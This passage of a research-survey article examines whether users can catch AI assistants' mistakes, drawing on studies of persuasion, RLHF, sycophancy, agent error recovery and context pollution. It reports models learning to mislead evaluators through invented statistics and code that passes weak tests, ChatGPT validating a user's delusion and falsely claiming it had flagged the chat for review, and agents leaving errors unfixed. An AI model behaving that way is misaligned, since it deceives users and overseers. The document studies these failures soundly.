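A detection rate would also depend on the kinds of error in the sample, because users can find some errors just by rereading. One student in Ammari and colleagues' study asked how many of four statements about automata (abstract models of simple computers) were true. ChatGPT marked three as true and then gave the total as two. The student could have caught this without knowing anything about automata. Catching the miscalculated mean required only the scores and a calculator. A broken instruction can be just as easy to spot. Another student told ChatGPT to use only the R functions taught in class, and anyone with a list of those functions could check the code against it.

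An error can be hard to see even when the evidence is on the screen. In a question about subsets, ChatGPT overlooked that the number 6 belonged to both of the sets the student had typed in. The student spotted the mistake, but a reader who couldn't follow the mathematics would probably have missed it. Even when a user notices a contradiction, it shows only that something is wrong, not what. If an assistant gives the Louvre's closing day as Monday in one reply and Tuesday in another, the user still has to look up the correct day.

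Users seem to miss contradictions too. In the study of 100,000 conversations, Potts and Sudhof found that confident wrong answers that users accepted were strongly associated with replies in which ChatGPT contradicted itself. They interpret this as users overlooking the contradictions.

The conversation may contain no clue that a fact is false. The number 11195 looks as plausible for an asteroid as 8758, and the invented sterilization case reads like a real one. Similarly, one survey respondent had received references that didn't exist, and the only way to discover that is to look for them.

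About 11% of the people who answered Kelley and colleagues' question on checking said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. This habit would catch an assistant that marks three statements true and then gives the total as two. It wouldn't help a tourist who doesn't know the Louvre's hours and is wrongly told that it closes on Mondays, because that answer looks plausible. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for a suspicious result may skip checking when errors are hard to detect. A safer rule would be to decide whether to check based on how the answer will be used. For example, a tourist would look up any opening time before buying a ticket, however convincing the reply.

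## Can people spot a wrong answer that is argued well?

In the Louvre example, the assistant gave the wrong day without a reason. If the tourist had asked for one, it could have replied that many European museums close on Mondays, which is true and would have made the mistake more believable. An argument gives the user more to check, but also more reasons to accept the answer. Researchers have studied this by having models argue for answers known to be wrong.

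### Assistants with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an assistant is. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. The average score in the first experiment was 49%, no better than guessing.

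Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterward. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

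| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant right in all four earlier chats | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: one the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: one the participant was sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: one the participant was sure of and had right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

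People relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong four times than on one that had been right four times, but only when they received feedback. Without feedback, the assistant that had been wrong persuaded slightly more people in Experiment 3 than the one that had been right, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers assigned feedback at random among 420 students, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times with different students.

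### Why the figure was 61% in one experiment and 21% in another

After four confirmed errors, the assistant still persuaded 61% of participants in Experiment 1 but only 21% in Experiment 3. The main difference was participants' confidence in their own answers, which on the fifth question averaged 21% in Experiment 1 and 95% in Experiment 3.

Unsure people also change their minds more readily without any argument. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of a random switch as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence from 0 to 1, so the chance falls from one half at no confidence to zero at complete certainty. This gives about 40% for Experiment 1 and 3% for Experiment 3. Subtracting these from the observed rates leaves 21 percentage points in Experiment 1 and 18 in Experiment 3, so the discredited assistant may have had about as much influence in both. The comparison is rough because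 the formula is an assumption about how people guess, and the observed 21% in Experiment 3 was not significantly above the chance level.

The effect of switching also differed between the experiments. In Experiment 1 the assistant was right in about half of the fifth conversations, so some of the 61% who switched replaced a wrong answer with a right one. In Experiment 3 the assistant was always wrong in the fifth conversation, even for the group in which it had been right four times, so the 67% who switched in that group gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Among people with the same kind of assistant but no feedback, 38% did so.

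Calibrated trust means relying on an assistant more when it is accurate and less when it is not. The participants with feedback came closer to this because they adjusted their reliance to the assistant's record. But a good record made them more likely to accept the assistant's first mistake.

### Why a record of past answers isn't enough

A transcript preserves every answer an assistant has given, so a user might expect to judge its reliability by looking back. The user can only count the answers they believe, however. Suppose an assistant is right a fraction *p* of the time, and the user believes a right answer with probability *r* and a wrong one with probability *w*. The share of its answers that the user believes is then

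*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

If *r* and *w* are equal, this share does not depend on *p*, and someone looking back learns nothing about accuracy. This was roughly true of the fifth question in Experiment 2, where participants were unsure and the assistant persuaded about nine in ten of them, with no detectable difference between right and wrong answers.

People did better on questions they felt sure about. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants who got no feedback sided with the assistant in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. That difference could have served as a warning about an assistant that was always wrong. Yet on the fifth question, people who had talked to the consistently wrong assistant followed it at least as often as the others did.

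Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. That caution was reasonable, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who counted every disagreement as the assistant's error would often have blamed the assistant when it was right.

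The agreements were no more informative, because the assistant was designed to agree with each participant twice and disagree twice in the first four conversations, whether it was always right or always wrong. In everyday use, agreement can be a better clue. Jones and colleagues discuss a study by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which people learned to judge advisers without feedback, partly by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. This works when people's own answers are mostly right. A historian could judge an assistant this way on questions about their own period, but not about tax law.

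Some wrong answers are also so far off that they discredit their source. In an earlier study (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people estimated the dates of historical events with help from advisers and could recognize poor advice without learning the right dates. For example, an adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 obviously knows little about it. When there are only two plausible options, a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the adviser is unreliable.

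To find out which past answers were wrong, a user needs a source outside the conversation, such as an answer key, a museum's website or a test that runs the assistant's code. Even a few checks can expose a very poor assistant. If a user checks five past answers, an assistant that is right half the time has about a 3% chance of getting all five right (0.5⁵), while one that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). Five correct answers therefore make it unlikely that the assistant is very unreliable, but they don't show that the sixth answer is safe to use unchecked.

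Feedback in real life is often late or ambiguous. Someone who follows an assistant's career advice and fails to get a job may never know whether the advice was to blame. Users also tend to ask about things they don't know, so their questions are more like the ones participants were unsure about in Experiments 1 and 2 than the ones they were confident about in Experiment 3.

### What the argument added

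In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a short message naming the supposedly correct answer, with no explanation and no chance to reply. Overall, 17% of them switched answers on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. When the source had been wrong four times and participants had received no feedback, 16% switched after the short message and 48% after a conversation. Everyone who switched gave up a correct answer, so the argument caused much of the harm.

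Feedback also affected how persuasive hints were. Among people who got feedback, helpful hints persuaded 25% and unhelpful hints persuaded 6%. Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence that a good record helped a conversational assistant more than it helped a source of hints. People may simply have learned that the source was usually right, as they would with an accurate weather forecast, without forming anything like a personal relationship with it.

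Experiment 4 compared human advisers with a newer model, GPT-5. The researchers recruited American adults online, gave all of them feedback, and assigned both the human advisers and the model an answer to defend. Across the five conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record helped only the model. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%.

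Participants weren't told whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and its explanations were usually better. When defending a right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. One human adviser wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Such errors may have made human advisers less convincing when they were right.

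People found wrong answers harder to resist when they came from GPT-5 than when they came from human advisers. On the last question, human advisers defending a wrong answer succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5. Knowing how to tell when a colleague is bluffing may not help someone spot an assistant's wrong answer.

### Errors that were there to find

The wrong arguments usually contained something a participant could have challenged. Jones and colleagues used another model to label the conversations. They found at least one false statement in 94% of the conversations where an AI assistant defended a wrong answer, and in 7% of those where it defended a right one. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample, and the model's labels matched theirs about as well as their labels matched each other's.

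Some wrong answers were also hard for the AI assistant to defend consistently. One question asked participants when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9. When the researchers told the assistant to argue for day 5, it abandoned that answer in 54% of conversations, although it abandoned only 8% of wrong answers overall. A participant could have found this error by working back one day from day 10.

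However, an answer can contain a false statement and still reach the right conclusion. GPT-5 correctly argued that the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. But in several conversations it wrote that Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm tall on a ball 57 mm across, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. A user who checked that number would find the error and might then reject a correct answer.

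People who said they liked effortful thought were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who claimed more expertise in the subject were not. Participants were also persuaded more often when the assistant flattered them, though the researchers didn't deliberately vary flattery, so it may not have been the cause. An assistant can also mislead people without flattering them. GPT-5 flattered people much less often than GPT-4.5 did on the same questions, but it used more misleading statements when defending wrong answers.

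### How far the results apply to ordinary chats

The participants in the first three experiments were all psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. They earned nothing extra for being right, which may have made them less careful. The adults in Experiment 4 also adjusted to the AI assistant's record when they got feedback, but that experiment had no group without feedback. The finding that people can't judge an assistant without outside information therefore comes only from the students.

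The conversations were also short, averaging 1.2 minutes in Experiment 1 despite a five-minute limit. Five conversations in one sitting are also very different from months of use, when people may discover some errors by acting on the advice. Participants answered again immediately after each conversation, so the results don't show how long the effect lasted.

The percentages in these experiments don't measure how often people accept errors in everyday use. An ordinary assistant's mistakes are mostly unintentional, and it isn't told to defend them. It is also usually right, unlike the worst assistant in the experiments. Its errors could be easier to resist because it defends them less strongly, or harder because people trust it more. The fifth conversation also forced a disagreement, whereas a tourist who doesn't know when the Louvre closes has no answer of their own to defend.

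### How training can make errors more convincing

Models can learn to sound right without being told to mislead anyone. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds that get high ratings. If raters miss some errors, training can favour answers whose errors are hard to see.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models of that period. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the model was trained on human ratings and 65.1% afterward, although the model had barely become more accurate. When a different set of ratings was used for training, the rate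 rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In another task, a model wrote computer programs, which other evaluators had ten minutes to run and test. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Before the training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, so evaluators could spot the error just by reading. The trained model contradicted itself less often. It invented statistics that sounded relevant or quoted parts of the passage selectively. Its programs passed the simple tests people usually wrote but failed more thorough ones. Training had therefore removed many of the clues that people could find in a transcript alone.

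These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than those of 2026 and developers have changed their methods. The time limit was also very tight for passages of about 5,000 tokens. But the evaluators were experienced readers or programmers, were paid more for correct judgments, and had access to the evidence they needed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness, it misled people far less often, so the problem came from relying on imperfect human approval.

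*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness in people who evaluated answers from several models. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure and accepted well-formed wrong answers.

### Persuasion and the number of claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had researched them in advance. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI increased donations by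 more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and speeds, the number fell to 12 and the models did no better than the debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A transcript would keep all 37 claims, but checking them at an assumed two minutes each would take more than an hour, while the conversation itself typically lasted 14 minutes.

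Changes of opinion about a policy proposal don't measure how well people detect errors, because a proposal has no correct answer and changing your mind about it isn't necessarily a mistake. The closest evidence is how participants rated, after the conversation, whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no relationship to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match). That suggests people had little sense of how accurate their partner had been overall, but a single rating can't show whether they doubted a particular claim. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

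### Conversations that make people more accurate

Arguments can also help people correct their own mistakes. In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues chose the last question so that half the participants had started with the right answer, and the adviser always argued for the answer the participant had not chosen. Accuracy rose from 50% to 61% after the conversations, because advisers persuaded more people when arguing for the right answer.

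Human advisers helped more than GPT-5 did. If half the people started out right and half wrong, the success rates imply a final accuracy of about 66% with human advisers and 58% with GPT-5. GPT-5 was better at correcting wrong answers, but it also talked more people out of right ones.

Comparing conversations with bare hints supports the same conclusion. In the early rounds of Experiment 3, without feedback, hints that contradicted participants persuaded 25% of them when right and 32% when wrong, while conversations persuaded 81% when right and 48% when wrong. Having an argument to examine made people somewhat more willing to accept wrong answers, but much more willing to accept right ones. This benefit depended on how confident people were in their own answer. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that being right gave an AI assistant an advantage of about 17 percentage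 points with people who were 90% sure, but only about 1 point with people who were 50% sure.

Other researchers have found larger benefits from conversations meant to inform. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who used conversations with AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and by Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that such conversations increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. But they also cite a later study by Costello and colleagues (2026) in which models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a persuasive conversation leaves someone better informed depends largely on which side the model takes.

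### Allan Brooks and a million words

In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer and tell the participants at the end. Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada with no history of mental illness, had no such help when he came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered an enormously important mathematical formula. ChatGPT encouraged the belief and led him to think that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly...* that the conversation took 300 hours over about three weeks.

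The transcript contained the whole conversation, but rereading it at 250 words a minute would have taken about 67 hours. Rereading also wouldn't have provided independent evidence, because the replies that seemed to confirm the formula came from the same assistant. In a Longreads excerpt from the New York Times report, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can find it hard to recognize that they have strayed into absurdity and to change course.

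Brooks finally gave up the belief with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in the conversation. Gemini could have made the same mistake, but it gave Brooks a judgment that didn't come from ChatGPT.

Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support staff repeatedly and sent them excerpts from the conversation. According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript, the staff's replies were mostly generic and included advice on personalization settings. Adler also found that OpenAI had software that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks, but that its warnings weren't connected to the company's other safety measures. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

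Even after Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been reinforcing his delusions, it claimed that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no ability to do. Adler had worked at the company for four years and knew of no such feature, but he found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added one. The company confirmed that it hadn't.

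## When a user objects, does the assistant correct the right thing?

Many errors never draw an objection. When a user does object, the assistant has to work out whether the objection is sound. "Are you sure?" is useful if the assistant has wrongly said that the Louvre closes on Mondays. If it has correctly said Tuesdays, the question can only leave the answer unchanged or make it wrong. The user often doesn't know whether the original answer was right.

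### Four outcomes of an objection

An objection can end in four ways, depending on whether the first answer was right and what the assistant does next. The examples are invented.

| First answer | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right (Tuesdays) | Kept | The user suggests Mondays, and the assistant explains why it is Tuesdays |
| Right (Tuesdays) | Abandoned | The user suggests Mondays, and the assistant apologizes and agrees |
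| Wrong (Mondays) | Corrected | The user suggests Tuesdays, and the assistant agrees |
| Wrong (Mondays) | Not corrected | The assistant insists on Mondays, or changes its answer to Wednesdays |

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, leads it to abandon right answers, while stubbornness leads it to keep wrong ones. Always giving way or never giving way would fix one failure but worsen the other, because the assistant would treat sound and mistaken corrections alike.

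*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong "regressive sycophancy" and a change from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy". The model may have agreed for the same reason in both cases, even though the second change gives the user the right answer. A transcript often doesn't show why the model changed its answer. In Ammari and colleagues' study, for example, ChatGPT may have recalculated the mean before accepting the student's figure, or it may simply have agreed.

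Most earlier studies of models under challenge counted only the right answers they abandoned, according to *Room to Reconsider* (2026). To know whether a challenge does more good than harm, researchers also need to count corrections. Suppose a model's first answers are right a fraction *a* of the time, and after a challenge it keeps a fraction *k* of the right ones and corrects a fraction *c* of the wrong ones. If the user challenges every answer, the model's accuracy afterward is

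*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

### "Are you sure?" and arithmetic

Lachenmaier and colleagues measured both rates with 2,511 solvable and 2,600 unsolvable word problems. The right response to an unsolvable problem was to say that it had no answer. One of these problems asks how many crayons Faye has if she puts −6 in each of 16 rows, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −96.

The table applies the reported rates to 1,000 solvable problems, each followed by "Are you sure?" The DeepSeek model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. The numbers for GPT-4o are approximate because the paper gives ranges.

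| | DeepSeek model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 950 | 970 |
| Right answers kept | 538 (56.6%) | 963 (about 99%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 33 (about 65%) | 2 (5–10%) |
| Right after the challenge | 571 | 965 |

A three-word question thus cut the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 95% to about 57%. The model corrected most of its 50 mistakes but also abandoned many of its 950 right answers. Even if it had corrected every mistake, it would have had to keep about 95% of its right answers to maintain its original accuracy. (An appendix to the paper puts the model's average accuracy after the three kinds of challenge at 37%, which doesn't fit the rates in the main text, but the fall was steep on either figure.) GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy, but a user who had found a real mistake would usually have received the same wrong answer again.

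The DeepSeek model's tendency to change its answers helped it on the unsolvable problems, where only 18% of its first answers were right. After "Are you sure?" it kept 88% of its right answers and corrected roughly half of the wrong ones, which works out to an accuracy of 53% to 59%. GPT-4o started at 41% and stayed there, since it kept about three quarters of its wrong answers.

Claude was harder to classify. On solvable problems, it kept 98% of its right answers and corrected between 12% and 24% of its wrong ones, but it had made only about 50 mistakes, so the correction rate is based on just 6 to 12 corrections. It was easier to mislead on unsolvable problems, where it corrected at least a third of its wrong answers after the two neutral questions but only 13% when the researchers suggested 36 as the answer. Newer models have since replaced all five that Lachenmaier and colleagues tested,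 so these percentages don't describe current assistants.

### Firm or flexible?

Unlike the researchers, users don't challenge every answer. If they object mainly when something is wrong, an assistant that readily changes its answers does better than these totals suggest. The same rates for solvable problems show how much the results depend on which answers the user challenges.

| Out of 100 objections | DeepSeek model right afterward | GPT-4o right afterward |
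|---|---|---|
| 20 justified, 80 mistaken | 58 | 81 |
| 80 justified, 20 mistaken | 63 | 26 |

The two models would do equally well if about 43 of the 100 objections were justified. These figures are only illustrative, because the mistakes people notice may be easier or harder to fix than the ones in the experiment. But they suggest that no single level of firmness suits everyone. An accountant asking about accounts would do better with the flexible model, and a beginner who doubts every surprising answer with the firm one.

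Neither model was good at telling correct objections from mistaken ones. The DeepSeek model changed 43% of its right answers and somewhat more of its wrong ones, while GPT-4o changed few of either. An assistant that could tell the objections apart would change most of its wrong answers and very few of its right ones, which would suit both the accountant and the beginner.

### Right and wrong suggestions in medicine

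In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 17 models. They took multiple-choice questions from American and Indian medical exams and from difficult cases in medical journals, and spread the answer options over multiple turns. A model first chose between two options. The researchers then offered another and asked whether it would keep its answer or switch.

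In one test, the first choice was between a wrong diagnosis and "None of the above". If the model correctly chose "None of the above", the researchers offered either the right diagnosis or another wrong one. These are the results for the journal cases. (The text of the paper attributes some of them to the American exam, but its full table lists them here.)

| Model | Accepted the right diagnosis | Accepted a wrong diagnosis |
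|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 93.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 47.2% | 47.2% |

The first three models accepted the right diagnosis about equally often but differed greatly in how many wrong diagnoses they accepted. A test that counted only successful corrections would have given them similar scores. Guo and colleagues use the term "blind switching" for accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, as Qwen 3 did. They attribute this to a tendency to agree with the user, but a rate so close to half could also mean that the model was choosing arbitrarily.

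The more wrong suggestions a user makes, the more likely a model is to accept one. A model that accepts 20% of wrong suggestions will reject three in a row only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). GPT-5.2 kept "None of the above" as its answer through all the wrong diagnoses in 49% of the journal cases. It did better when it had a correct diagnosis to defend, finishing with the correct one in 76% of cases, compared with 79% when it saw all the options at once. An anxious patient who suggests one illness after another could therefore get a model to accept one of them, particularly if it has offered no diagnosis of its own.

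The newest model in the study was GPT-5.2, which the researchers used in January 2026. They also had the models answer directly, without working through the problem first, which may have made them perform worse than they do in ordinary use. *Room to Reconsider* finds that the balance between correct answers abandoned and wrong answers fixed depends on how much a model can write before it answers. When a model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can help it correct itself.

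Newer models vary widely too. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests them on statics, the study of forces in structures at rest, by having a simulated student cast doubt on correct work. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the work in 98.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 80% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 76%. All four confirmed correct work more often than they solved the problems themselves, so a model's ability in a subject doesn't fully predict how it responds to doubt. But this measure covers only the first two of the four outcomes, so a model that approved everything would score 100%.

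### When accurate feedback isn't enough

Models can also fail when every objection is justified. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and sometimes a full solution, to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback.

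Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify why Claude 3.7 still got some questions wrong after ten attempts. On four of the tests, o4-mini attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to Claude's resistance to clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faults in the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two wrong options, even though eliminating the options they had already tried would have led them to the right one.

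The researchers could not explain why models resisted correction. Models were no more resistant when their confidence in the first answer was high, when the subject was familiar or when a problem needed more steps. Different models also kept failing on different questions. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding those that had already failed helped somewhat, but accuracy still fell short.

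"Resistance" may be too strong for some of these failures. A model that can't solve a competition problem may follow the explanation as far as it can and still get the answer wrong. Claude 3.7 and the Llama models in the study are also out of date. For a user, though, the result is the same whether the model ignored a sound objection or couldn't use it. A user who knows the answer can avoid part of the difficulty by stating it, which GPT-4.1 mini wasn't allowed to do.

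### What to put in an objection

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared objections that contained different amounts of information. They started with good replies to difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a model insert one error into each. For example, the model might remove the condition from a command that deletes inactive accounts, so that it deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty replies.

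| What the model received | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the reply | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A statement that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Instructions for fixing it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra piece of information helped both models, and the weaker one gained more. The stronger model could find most of the errors without help once it had a reason to look. All the objections were justified, so the experiment shows how to get an error fixed but not how to avoid changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

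Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used objections from real conversations. When shown the user's comment, Gemini fixed 89% of the problems and Qwen fixed 53%, compared with 70% and 26% without it. These figures are less reliable because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check.

It is riskier for a user to propose a specific answer than to describe a problem. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that naming an answer made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to end up with that answer. This is useful if the user is right but harmful otherwise. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15–34% after a false counter-claim.

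*Not One Belief* (2026) points out that many studies of sycophancy have combined the two parts of an objection, the disagreement and the proposed answer. A user can separate them. Someone who has read on the museum's website that the Louvre closes on Tuesdays should say so and paste in the sentence. Someone who only vaguely remembers finding it closed on a Tuesday would do better to ask the assistant to check the closing day, without offering a guess.

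Lachenmaier and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B, the weakest model they tested on solvable problems, fit this advice. It kept 64% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and 63% when the researchers suggested 36 as the answer. When they repeated its own answer and asked whether that was correct, it kept 92% of its right answers and corrected 62% of its wrong ones. At those rates, its accuracy would have risen from 85% to about 88%. The wording made much less difference to GPT-4o, so users can't count on the same benefit from every assistant.

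A revised reply can also contain new mistakes. The people who checked samples for Don-Yehiya and colleagues said they couldn't rule this out, because the replies were long and covered many subjects. The transcript normally contains both versions, so the user can compare them. Asking another model to choose between them is less dependable. When only one of Gemini's two revisions had fixed the inserted error, a stronger Gemini model chose the fixed one just 55% of the time.

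### Repairing replies that users disliked

This weakness in automated judging affects some of the most recent evidence. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 cases from a large Chinese assistant, starting with conversations in which users had given negative feedback. Seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote new replies. The study used a reward model, which is software trained to predict people's preferences, to judge whether each reply would satisfy the user.

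The new replies passed in 42.9% of cases overall, 54.8% of those involving factual errors, and about a third of those where the original reply was too long or badly formatted. Factual errors made up only 6.8% of the cases.

Hong and colleagues call this figure a repair rate, but it doesn't measure how assistants respond to being told they are wrong, because only 11.5% of the original conversations contained an explicit complaint. A satisfactory reply may also be false, since people often accept well-argued wrong answers. In a separate test, the reward model picked the reply that users had preferred in 77% of pairs, or 82% when it also had a profile of the user. Human judges did so in 83%. The reward model is therefore a fair substitute for a user's opinion, but not for a fact-check.

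### An apology is not a correction

When an assistant makes an error while acting on the user's behalf, correcting it takes more than rewording a reply. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied such errors in *SecondChance*, which tested agents, models that use other software to carry out tasks such as changing a phone plan or making a payment. They collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from just after the mistake.

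A full recovery meant undoing the error, leaving everything else intact and finishing the task. In the tasks with a simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user what had happened. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent corrected the error, then the share in which it fully recovered.

| What the agent was told | GPT-6.1-sol, the best model | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21%, 16% | 2%, 2% |
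| That an earlier action was an error | 21%, 15% | 2%, 2% |
| Which action it was | 27%, 16% | 2%, 2% |
| How to repair it | 43%, 27% | 11%, 5% |

Telling most models that there was an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference to how often they recovered. Recovery rates look especially low because 15 errors could not be undone and the researchers knew of no fix for another 57. The researchers also left GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini out of one of the three sets of tasks. Even with a repair plan for errors that had a known fix, the best model fully recovered only 54% of the time. Saying "that was wrong" is therefore less likely to help when an agent has changed something than when a chatbot has misstated a fact.

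Some agents admitted errors but didn't fix them. In telephone-support tasks where a fix existed, the small model gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of its attempts with a repair plan and corrected none of them. Qwen3-4B told the user in 67% and corrected 17%. A chat assistant may likewise apologize for giving the wrong closing day and then give another wrong one.

An assistant can correct an error before apologizing, or without apologizing at all. When GPT-6.1-sol learned which action was wrong, it usually fixed the error first and told the user afterward. Dokme and colleagues counted this as a full recovery if the agent met the other conditions, and it took fewer steps than asking for permission. To find out whether an objection worked, a user needs to check the statement or setting that was wrong, because an assistant can finish the task without fixing the error. In one set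 of tasks, agents completed the user's request 84 times but left the original error in place in 40 of those cases, including some where a duplicate payment remained.

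## Why does a mistake keep its influence after it has been corrected?

An assistant can accept an objection, give the right answer and still go back to the mistake later. This happens because the application adds the correction to the end of the context and leaves the mistaken text where it was.

Suppose the tourist in the Louvre example checks the museum's website, points out the mistake, and gets an apology and a new plan. Some turns later, the tourist asks for a complete itinerary. The context then includes these four messages, among others. The model receives the first two columns but not the third.

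| Who wrote it | Message (invented) | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | "The Louvre closes on Mondays" | No |
| Assistant | "Go on Tuesday" | No, because it relied on the first message |
| User | "The website says it closes on Tuesdays" | Yes |
| Assistant | "Sorry, you're right. Go on Monday" | Yes |

The model has to infer from the order and wording of the messages which statements now hold. This is harder when a new message could either replace an earlier one or add to it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a word problem piece by piece. One message said that four students each drank 1.5 quarts of tea at a party, and the next said that 16 students each drank 2 quarts. Ten quarts were left over, and GPT-5.2 had to work out how many gallons the party had started with. It treated the second group as a replacement for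 the first and answered 10.5 gallons. The right answer is 12 gallons (6 + 32 + 10 = 48 quarts), which GPT-5.2 gave when the researchers removed its earlier replies.

### Context pollution

Context pollution is the influence of wrong or outdated text that remains in the context. Huang and colleagues use the term for the effects of a model's own earlier replies. They found examples by using newer models to replay recorded conversations.

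In one of these, a user was writing an Android app with Vico, a software library for drawing charts. GPT-5.2 produced code with invented import paths, which tell a program where to find each part of a library. The user then said the code was wrong and showed the proper way to use Vico. GPT-5.2 replied "You're right" and corrected the function names, but it kept the invented paths in that reply and the next. When its earlier replies were left out of the context, it wrote the correct paths. A user who checked only the function names would have thought the correction had worked.

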